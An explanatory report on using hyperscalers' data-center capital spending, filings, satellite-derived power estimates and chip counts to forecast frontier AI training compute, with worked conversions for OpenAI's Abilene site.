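# Data-center spending commitments as early indicators of frontier AI training compute

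## What is the signal, and what is it meant to predict?

Companies train large AI models in data centers, which require money, land, electricity and usually a year or more of construction. Much of this preparation is public. Companies tell investors how much they expect to spend, apply for permits, sign contracts for power and announce projects such as Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and its partners. They mostly keep private how much computing goes into any particular model, but an observer can try to estimate how large the next models will be from these public commitments. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how much of the announced spending ends up as computing used to train those models.

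### Training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. The standard for "most capable" keeps changing and is hard to write into law, so legislators have instead chosen a quantity they can count. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

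The usual unit for such totals is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2024 iPad Pro would need around 400,000 years to do the same number of operations.

Developers use those operations in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and has its internal numbers adjusted slightly after each error. In post-training, developers shape the result with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the good attempts. Inference comes afterwards and means running the model to produce outputs, for customers or inside the company. The border between training and inference has become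 less clear, because reinforcement learning requires the model to produce a great many attempts for scoring. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, treats this as a question with consequences for policy. A developer that scales up inference may be serving its customers better, or it may be supporting a more elaborate training program inside the lab.

"Training compute" here means the total FLOP used in the final training run of a released model, including pre-training and post-training. It excludes compute used for earlier experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Research compute is a broader category that includes all of these and the final run.

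Training compute matters mostly because adding more of it has improved models with unusual regularity. A developer can spend more FLOP by making a model larger, by training it on more data, or both, and researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as those quantities grow. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of a report by more than 100 AI experts, also lists better algorithms and larger, better datasets as drivers of progress. Compute is the only one of these drivers that requires data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that the amount used in frontier training runs has grown around fivefold per year.

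In at least one well-known case, training compute fell while models improved. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that heavy post-training could get more out of fewer FLOP. OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to the larger model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the decision largely to lack of time. Scaling up post-training takes extensive testing and carefully designed data, both harder to manage on a bigger model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Even a perfect forecast of training compute would therefore not perfectly predict capability. Forecasting compute and forecasting capability need to be treated as separate questions, starting with compute.

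### From money to a model

Between a company's decision to spend and the model that eventually comes out, there are seven steps.

1. Financing. A company sets aside cash, borrows, or finds a partner who will. Its spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips is its capital expenditure, or capex. Its own public forecast of that spending, which usually comes with the quarterly results, is guidance.
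2. Land and power. Someone buys or leases a site and secures electricity for it, from the grid, from generators on the site, or from both.
3. Construction. Contractors put up the buildings, the electrical equipment and the cooling. Large sites open in stages, one building or group of buildings at a time.
4. Chip delivery. The AI chips arrive and start running. These are processors specialized for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.
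5. Allocation. Whoever controls the chips divides them among experiments, training, inference and, often, outside customers.
6. The training run. A developer commits a large block of chips to one model for weeks or months.
7. Release. The model goes out to users, after testing, or stays inside the company.

The company that spends the money is often not the one that trains the model. Most of the capex comes from hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages follow the spending of five of them: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. Google and Meta own theirs, but their frontier labs get only part of it. A hyperscaler's capex therefore pays for computing that several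 developers and many ordinary businesses will share.

Analysts measure the start of the chain in dollars, the middle mostly in power, and the end in FLOP. Power figures often cause confusion because they can refer either to IT power, which is what the computing equipment can draw, or to facility power, which adds cooling and electrical losses and is typically about 1.3 times as large. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance as a mixed collection of hardware. Converting between these units requires assumptions about prices, efficiency and how heavily the chips are used.

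OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the middle of the chain. The developer, Crusoe, planned to bring the site to full size about two years after construction began, using on-site gas generation at first and a larger grid connection later. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) infers from the cooling equipment in a satellite photograph taken that September that two buildings were probably already in full operation. By November 2026 the site, whose hardware Oracle owns, ranked second in the world by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database. An outsider could follow nearly all of this from permits, company statements and photographs.

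Outsiders can follow the chain clearly up to the delivery of the chips, but not how the chips are then allocated. Truck-sized chillers are hard to hide, but nothing on the roof of a data center reveals which company is using the chips that day, or whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. Epoch AI's researchers say they often don't know who uses a finished site. This makes prediction difficult, because training compute depends on how the chips are allocated.

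A data center also generally costs more than a training run, so a $30 billion data center does not imply a model that cost $30 billion to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares the cost of building a frontier cluster with the cost of a frontier training run for successive generations of models, and the cluster generally falls in a cost bracket about ten times higher. A training run uses the cluster for only a few months, while the cluster lasts for years and its owner has plenty of other work for it.

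### What a good leading indicator does

In economics, a leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to move before the one being predicted. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten of them into a monthly index for the United States, including building permits for new private housing and manufacturers' orders for capital goods such as machinery. The index anticipates turning points in the business cycle by around seven months, according to The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December*.

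Among familiar indicators, building permits are the most similar to data-center announcements. A builder normally needs a permit before breaking ground, so a rise in permits precedes a rise in construction, jobs, lumber sales and finished houses. Such an indicator can be good or bad in three separate ways.

The simplest requirement is lead time, meaning that the signal has to arrive early enough for someone to act on it. For data centers, lead time runs from when outsiders can first see a commitment to when a model appears, so it depends on the type of commitment. Earlier signals, such as a power contract that may be signed long before concrete is poured, tend to be less reliable than later ones, such as a photograph of working chillers.

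Reliability depends on how often the signal gives a false alarm or misses something it should have predicted. Established indicators give false alarms too. After permits and share prices rose in November 2024, The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index November 2024* (2024) reported that the index no longer signaled an impending recession. The recession it had signaled earlier never came. With data centers, a false alarm is a site that a company announces and then delays, shrinks or drops. Crusoe, which built at Abilene, cut its plans for another Texas site, Goodnight, from seven buildings to perhaps three or four.

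The remaining test, a stable link to the target, is the one spending commitments are most likely to fail. A permit for a house yields roughly one house, as it did thirty years ago. Suppose builders began turning a growing share of permitted houses into offices. The permits would still be early and credible, but they would predict housing less and less accurately. AI chips can switch uses far more easily than houses can. Even at OpenAI, whose compute went mostly to research and development in 2024, Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half in 2025.

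Capacity becomes an unreliable predictor of training compute when the share going to final training runs drifts over time or varies widely from one model to the next. A low share is not a problem by itself. If developers always put one-twentieth of their computing into the final run, doubling capacity would still double training compute, and a forecaster would only need to know that fraction.

### Why AI safety planners want one

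People who work on the risks of advanced AI spend much of their effort on slow work such as writing laws, building tests for dangerous capabilities, securing data centers against theft, and hiring government staff who understand the subject. They would therefore like to know in advance how large a jump is coming. Familiar industry statistics such as revenue, user numbers, and benchmark scores are little help because they describe models that already exist, whereas data-center construction has to start before the training run that needs it.

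Spending commitments can also help answer the claim that scaling has stopped working, which commentators tend to make when a year or two passes without a dramatically larger model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, objecting that people were declaring pre-training finished before the investment in computing had produced anything. He argued that sites like Stargate and xAI's Colossus 2 take time to build, and that the much larger runs can only come afterwards. This may be right or wrong about any given model, but anyone who knows when the sites open can check it. If they open and the larger runs still don't follow, there will be a much stronger case that scaling has stalled or that the money was going elsewhere.

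The sites are also so large that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI argues that this makes the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project a poor one, since that project was much easier to keep secret. A government could watch a rival's buildout without relying on its word. A regulator could similarly guess which companies are likely to cross a legal threshold such as California's, and roughly when.

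However, the signal covers only the top of the range of training compute. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Training such a model might not require a new data center.

### The target is an estimate too

A forecaster who uses housing permits can eventually count the houses, but training compute is harder to check because most leading developers have stopped publishing it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), part of its annual AI Index, notes that US models in recent years have come without directly reported training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found training compute among the topics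 on which they were most opaque. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because more than half of the indicators were new and several old ones became stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, gave its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and withheld it in 2025.

Even developers who let anyone download their models, and who have the least to hide, rarely document their training compute fully. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases and found that only two met the criterion for disclosing the compute of final training. The criterion was strict, and some of the releases that failed it did give chip-hours or compute budgets that an analyst could use.

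Epoch AI, whose model database Stanford HAI uses, estimates missing training compute values in three ways. It calculates compute from the hardware a developer used and how long it ran, or from the number of operations needed to train a model of a known size on a known quantity of data. Where neither is possible, it infers compute from models with similar benchmark scores. Estimates can differ widely. Transformer reports that some observers put an xAI training run at 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. That tenfold difference equals well over a year of growth at the usual pace.

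Two of these methods rely on assumptions that can mislead anyone testing the indicator. If an analyst estimates a model's training compute from the size of its cluster, and then finds that larger clusters go with larger training runs, the estimation method produced some of that correlation. Estimating compute from benchmark scores requires assuming that capability tracks compute, which fails in the cases where an estimate would be most useful, such as GPT-5. The cleanest evidence comes from developers' disclosures and from operation counts on models of known size, but very little of either exists for the largest recent models.

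## What do the technology companies' capital spending figures measure?

Outsiders have to estimate training compute, but the large technology companies publish their capital spending every quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally on the cloud-industry blog Platformonomics. That was 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024.

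| Year | Combined capex of the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 billion |
| 2021 | about $130 billion |
| 2022 | about $155 billion |
| 2023 | about $155 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance in late October) |

The figures up to 2025 are rough sums of the companies' reported results. They leave out Oracle, which owns the hardware at Abilene, as well as xAI and the smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

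The growth in capital spending since 2023 is far too large to be an accounting effect, but smaller changes are harder to interpret. A fall at one company may mean nothing, and a 10% rise may reflect more AI chips, more warehouses or a lease that happened to start in September.

### What the companies count

A company spreads capital expenditure (capex) over the asset's expected life as depreciation, rather than charging it all against one quarter's profit. For a data center, capex includes the land, the building, the electrical and cooling equipment, the network gear and the servers that hold the chips. It excludes running expenses such as electricity, salaries and ordinary rent.

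Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% went to data centers. Alphabet also stocks its own TPU systems to sell to other companies. Its capital spending excludes these AI chips because they count as inventory.

Microsoft divides its capital spending into "short-lived assets", mostly processors, and "long-lived assets", mostly buildings. Short-lived assets made up about half of its $34.9 billion in capex in the third quarter of 2025, according to the previous year's edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. A year later they made up about three-quarters of $45.2 billion, according to the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Total capex therefore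 rose by 30% while spending on short-lived assets almost doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of that increase came from higher memory and storage prices, and some of the equipment was ordinary CPUs or replacements for worn-out servers. Even so, the split is much more useful than the total for forecasting AI computing.

Amazon's total is the noisiest of the four because it combines spending on AI chips with spending on robots and warehouses for its enormous retail business. Amazon does publish separate spending for AWS, its cloud division, which accounted for $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 65%. By Platformonomics' count, the AWS share rose from under half in the second quarter of 2025 to 78.5% in the third. A forecaster who used Amazon's total would have missed most of that jump. Amazon's retail spending also helps explain why the combined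 total was flat in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because Amazon was cutting back on warehouses and delivery while the cloud companies moved money toward AI.

### Why the companies' figures are hard to compare

Leases cause much of the difficulty. A finance lease is close to buying on credit. The tenant uses a building or machine for most of its useful life, and records an asset and an associated debt in its accounts. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting.

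Suppose a company signs a 15-year finance lease on a data center with a principal value of $10 billion. Microsoft would add the full $10 billion to its capex in the quarter when the lease starts. Meta counts only the principal it repays, so the same lease would add an average of about $670 million a year. Amazon guides investors on cash capex, which would exclude the lease, although Fitzgerald adds finance leases back in its tally of Amazon's spending. If the contract were an operating lease, none of the three companies would count it.

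A change in accounting assumptions can change which category a lease falls into. In July 2026 Microsoft raised its assumed lifespan for a data center from 15 years to 25. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and a 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building's life but only 60% of a 25-year building's. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases and be excluded from capex. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion for this reason alone. An automated tracker would have recorded an 8% cut, even though Hood told investors on Microsoft's July call that, apart from the accounting change, the company's investment plans for the year remained the same.

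Meta can keep the cost of a building out of its capex by using outside investors' money to build it. In 2025 it set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a very large site in Louisiana. Meta's finance chief said that the construction cost would no longer appear in capex, and that the company would record its own 20% contribution under "other investing cash flows", a separate line in its accounts. Meta has since made a similar arrangement in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, with lease payments starting in 2028 and 2029. Capex will show very little of this spending until long after construction is under way.

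The accounting for rented cloud capacity is less predictable. Meta said in 2025 that it would get some of its computing from outside cloud providers and expected to record the cost as an expense, which would put the chips in the providers' capex. Microsoft also rents from smaller cloud companies, but at least some of those contracts count as finance leases, since late deliveries under them reduced its reported capex in the third quarter of 2026. Extending the total beyond the four companies therefore creates an opposite risk, double counting, because a small cloud company may report capex when it buys the chips and Microsoft may report it again when it leases them.

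### Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing appears

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their payments are an operating expense for them and revenue for the cloud companies. The corresponding capital spending appears in the cloud companies' accounts.

Microsoft's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled, gives some idea of OpenAI's share of its business. The commercial backlog grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI, according to Microsoft. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $215 billion of the total, or nearly a third. OpenAI's share of current sales was much smaller. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue over the same year came from customers other than frontier model companies, and an analyst on the October call put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue that quarter.

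An observer can't estimate OpenAI's computing power from Microsoft's capital spending, even roughly. Microsoft builds one pool of hardware and allocates it to whatever work looks most valuable, and OpenAI also rents from several suppliers. Estimating one developer's future computing power requires adding up the share of each supplier's spending that serves that developer, and the suppliers don't publish those shares.

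### What a filing shows about future spending

Reported capital spending covers a quarter that has already ended. American listed companies' quarterly (10-Q) and annual (10-K) filings also list what they have agreed to pay later, as Microsoft's 10-K for the year to June 2026 does.

| Item in the filing | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $115.9 billion | Year to June 2026 |
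| New finance leases | $24.6 billion | Year to June 2026 |
| Property and equipment not yet paid for | $26.7 billion | Unpaid at the end of June 2026 |
| Construction commitments | $34.6 billion | $29.8 billion due by June 2027 |
| Purchase commitments | $194.1 billion | $169.0 billion due by June 2027 |
| Leases not yet begun | $329.1 billion | Starting between fiscal 2027 and 2033 |

Cash spending is an incomplete measure because Microsoft had received a great deal of equipment that it had not yet paid for. These unpaid purchases had stood at $6.9 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also spent much more cash under "other investing", mainly to help secure components, and the property and equipment line does not include this money.

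Purchase commitments, which other filings may list as purchase obligations, are orders and contracts for goods that have not yet arrived. Microsoft's relate mainly to data centers and include take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. Together with the construction commitments, they amount to $199 billion of payments due in the twelve months to June 2027, 1.7 times the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment in the previous twelve months. Some of the money may go to items that never count as capex, but the total is a firmer sign of the following year's spending than a remark on an earnings call, and it covers a specific period.

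The leases look more impressive but are harder to use. They total $329.1 billion, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, as BTW Media points out in an analysis of the filing. The increase doesn't equal the value of new contracts, because some old leases will have started during the year and left the total. Some of the remaining leases depend on conditions that may not be met. The total includes leases starting next month and leases starting in 2033, and Microsoft doesn't say how many start in each year, where the buildings are or how much power they will have.

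Many companies also report construction in progress, the money already spent on assets that are not yet in use. A rise in this figure is a sign that more capacity is coming. Microsoft's filing does not report this figure. It lists $182.7 billion of buildings and improvements at cost, without separating finished data centers from unfinished ones.

Alphabet's commitments are larger still. They reached $811 billion at the end of June 2026, up nearly $500 billion in three months, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. By the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not begun. Together, these obligations total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8%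 in Q3* (2026). The June figure covered electricity, inventory and content licenses as well as chips and data centers, and only about a quarter of it was short-term, so dividing the total by the price of a chip would give a misleading count of chips.

### How accurate guidance has been

Guidance is the forward-looking figure that gets the most attention, and the easiest to change. A company can revise it every quarter and owes nothing if it spends less. The table compares each company's first guidance for a calendar year with its actual spending or, for 2026, with its guidance as of late October.

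| Company | 2024: first guidance, then outcome | 2025: first guidance, then outcome | 2026: first guidance, then latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A rise, no figure; $78 billion | About $105 billion; $128 billion | $200 billion; $220 billion |
| Alphabet | A rise, no figure; $53 billion | $75 billion; $91 billion | $175–185 billion; $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $30–35 billion; $39 billion | $60–65 billion; $72 billion | $115–135 billion; $135–145 billion |
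| Microsoft | No calendar-year figure; $76 billion | No calendar-year figure; $118 billion | $190 billion (April); $170 billion |

Amazon's first figure for 2025 is an annual rate based on a quarter that its chief executive described as representative. Its figures for actual spending are net of some sales and incentives, in line with its definition of cash capex.

All four of the numerical forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were too low. Spending was 15% to 22% above the midpoint each time, a surprisingly narrow range for three companies. Forecasts for 2026 have also been revised upward, but by less, around 10% to 12% at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Adding 15% to every first guidance would have worked well in all three years.

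Microsoft's guidance, which is mostly qualitative, was also too low. In July 2025 it expected capex to grow more slowly in the coming fiscal year than in the last one, but by October it expected faster growth. Its cash spending on property and equipment then rose by 80%, after a 45% rise the year before. Microsoft also told investors to expect about $30 billion of spending in the third quarter of 2025 and spent $34.9 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

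I would not treat the 15% rule as a law, though.

In October 2022, Meta forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, but it then cut costs and spent $28 billion. Companies' guidance seems to lag behind changes in their plans, making it too low when they are expanding and too high when they are cutting back.

Analysts did no better in the boom years. Goldman Sachs calculated in late 2025 that their consensus forecasts at the start of 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. Shortly before Microsoft announced its $190 billion plan in April 2026, the consensus was $154.6 billion, according to Briefs.co. Hood attributed $25 billion of the increase to higher component prices, so a good part of the analysts' underestimate came from prices rather than extra hardware.

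For the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft guided to more than $50 billion of capital spending, below the $56.02 billion that analysts expected, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. Part of that gap came from the new treatment of leases. Microsoft then spent $45.2 billion. Its cash spending also fell 14.3% short of analysts' expectations, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. Hood blamed other companies' late deliveries of capacity, now due in the first half of 2027, and cut the calendar-year figure from $175 billion to $170 billion. Microsoft counts a finance lease only when it starts, so the delay lowered its capex but would not have changed a measure based on signed contracts.

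The other 2026 figures still depend on a very large final quarter. Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in that quarter to reach its forecast range (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months, at least 40% more than it spent in the third quarter. More late deliveries could easily push some of this spending into 2027 and make the October guidance too high.

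The companies have so far given only qualitative guidance for 2027. Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly", Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be about 37% growth, roughly half the rate that the guidance implies for 2026.

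## How are dollars and megawatts converted into training compute?

Turning a spending forecast, such as Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027, into training compute takes three conversions. An analyst estimates how much power the money will equip, then how many chips that power can run, and finally how many operations those chips can perform during a training run. The last conversion uses a simple formula:

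> training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds of training

The chip's peak performance comes from its data sheet. Utilization is the share of that peak a training run achieves. Outsiders have to estimate utilization, the number of chips and the length of the run. Because the formula multiplies these figures, a twofold error in any one of them doubles or halves the compute estimate.

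### From dollars to power

An AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-center database. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. In November 2025 Epoch AI had estimated $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The drop probably reflects revised inputs more than cheaper data centers, since server prices rose steeply between the two estimates. Per gigawatt of facility power, both estimates come to roughly $30 billion.

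Other estimates vary more. In autumn 2025 the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia had told investors $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) on Investing.com. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later generations of chips. The two may also have differed in what power they counted. Bernstein put the cost at $5.9 million per rack of 72 Nvidia chips, so $35 billion would buy about 5,900 racks, and one gigawatt would supply each with 169 kilowatts. The rack itself draws only about 120 kilowatts, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026), so Bernstein was probably counting facility power.

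Microsoft's results allow a rough check of the $38 billion per gigawatt figure. Microsoft told investors that it added a gigawatt of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when its capital spending was $41 billion, enough to pay for 1.08 gigawatts at that rate. The close match is partly luck, because some of the money bought ordinary CPUs, some of the capacity may be in leased buildings that never appeared in capital spending, and Microsoft did not specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. But a true cost of $20 billion or $80 billion per gigawatt would be hard to reconcile with these results.

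Dividing one year's capex by $38 billion can still give a misleading estimate of the computing added, because companies pay for buildings earlier than for chips. Chips have shorter lead times, as Hood explained on the same call, so the company can commit to them later and slow down if demand weakens. The estimate is therefore too high for a year of heavy construction spending and too low for a year spent filling finished buildings.

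### Estimating power from satellite photographs

Outsiders can estimate a data center's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, without seeing any accounts. Nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses becomes heat, and a site that has to remove hundreds of megawatts of it generally needs cooling equipment large enough to see from space.

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, and sometimes by searching satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for newly cleared ground in satellite images and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together distinguish a data center from warehouses and factories, which can look similar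 from above.

The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. They have fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas do the rest:

> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
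> facility power = IT power × peak overhead ratio

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies as well as the computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence.

One Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

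Most checks of the model used indirect reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and its estimates fell between 77% and 118% of those values. The researchers had tuned the model using the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. They think an IT power estimate will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, although manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying equipment can also cause errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

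Air-quality permits provide a second estimate. A data center normally needs one because its diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the permit documents list the number and size of the generators. Many operators install enough generators to power the whole site, in which case their total capacity is a good guide to peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup capacity. A permit also describes a plan, which the company may change. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

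In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a partial reply published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), agrees that the chips can't be seen but argues that the images are useful for checking what companies announce. Its two case studies, of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, both found inconsistencies between the announcements and the activity on the ground.

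In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 15% at 13 sites in late 2025. By December 3 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database tends to miss sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find, and Amazon's standard cloud buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. These omissions probably matter more for estimating a company's total computing capacity than for spotting the few sites large enough for a record training run.

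### From power to chips

The next conversion divides a site's IT power by the power that each chip requires:

> number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the CPUs, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, along with other IT equipment in the building. Epoch AI derived it from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 rack, and the factor varies somewhat for other servers.

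Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first Abilene building has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 50,000 chips. That is 2,060 watts per chip, of which about 1,180 go to the chip itself. Each chip has the peak performance of roughly 2.5 H100s, so the building holds 127,000 H100e. Eight such buildings, the last of which probably opened in early November 2026, have 824 megawatts and 1.019 million H100e, or about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. The power figure is fairly reliable, because Oracle told investors in September that the first six buildings represented 618 megawatts, which is exactly 103 each. The site's estimated cost of $31.2 billion is less reliable, because Epoch AI calculates it from the power at a standard $38 billion per gigawatt rather than from what Oracle and its partners paid.

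Analysts usually have to guess which chips a building contains. Epoch AI bases its guess on what the owner had bought by the previous quarter, so it assumes that a Google building opening in early 2026 holds a mix of two recent kinds of TPU. Treating facility power as IT power inflates the estimate of computing capacity. At Abilene, where facility power is nearly 1.2 gigawatts, this error would raise the estimate by 43%. Across the 99 sites in a later count by Epoch AI, facility power exceeds IT power by 20–50%.

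### From chips to FLOP

Suppose OpenAI used the whole Abilene site for a single 90-day training run. This assumption gives an upper limit because, as Epoch AI cautions, a data center can run many workloads at once or serve several users. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

1. Multiplying this peak by 1.019 million H100e gives about 1.01 × 10^21 FLOP per second for the site.
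2. At 35% utilization, the site achieves about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days contain 7.78 million seconds, so the run uses about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is more than five times the estimate for Grok 4. A run using the whole site would pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. A run on 100,000 chips of 2.5 H100e each, about a quarter of the site, would reach 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days, still somewhat more than the estimate for Grok 4.

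The table changes the assumptions while keeping the whole site.

| Number format | Utilization | Duration | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 35% | 90 days | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit | 15% | 90 days | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 45 days | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 180 days | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 90 days | 5.5 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit | 15% | 45 days | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 180 days | 1.1 × 10^28 |

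The last two rows differ by a factor of 19, although the chips are the same.

Utilization is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. In one set of simulations that van Berkel reproduces, communication took 20–50% of training time, depending on the chip generation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training, but they were studying Chinese developers whose H800 chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. Van Berkel cites 40–70% for frontier models. The worked example's 35% is at the top of Denain and Wu's range and below van Berkel's.

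Reinforcement learning lowers average utilization because generating the model's attempts uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilization during this stage at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the figure is uncertain. If the Abilene run spent half its time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, its total would fall from 2.7 × 10^27 to about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The same chips will therefore yield fewer FLOP as post-training grows. This utilization differs from the share of a site's power capacity in use, which averages 60–80%, because a chip waiting for data still draws electricity.

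The number format matters because chips can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and it defines an H100e by its 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Only one model in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, used 8-bit numbers. Switching to them should gain less than the table implies. If a run spends 30% of its time on communication and 70% on arithmetic, doubling the arithmetic speed makes the whole run only about 54% faster, so utilization falls.

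Data sheets can lead to two more factor-of-two errors. Nvidia normally quotes a peak speed that applies only when the chip can skip part of the calculation, which is twice the figure relevant to most training. Nvidia also uses "GB200" to mean a pair of GPUs, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 single GPUs.

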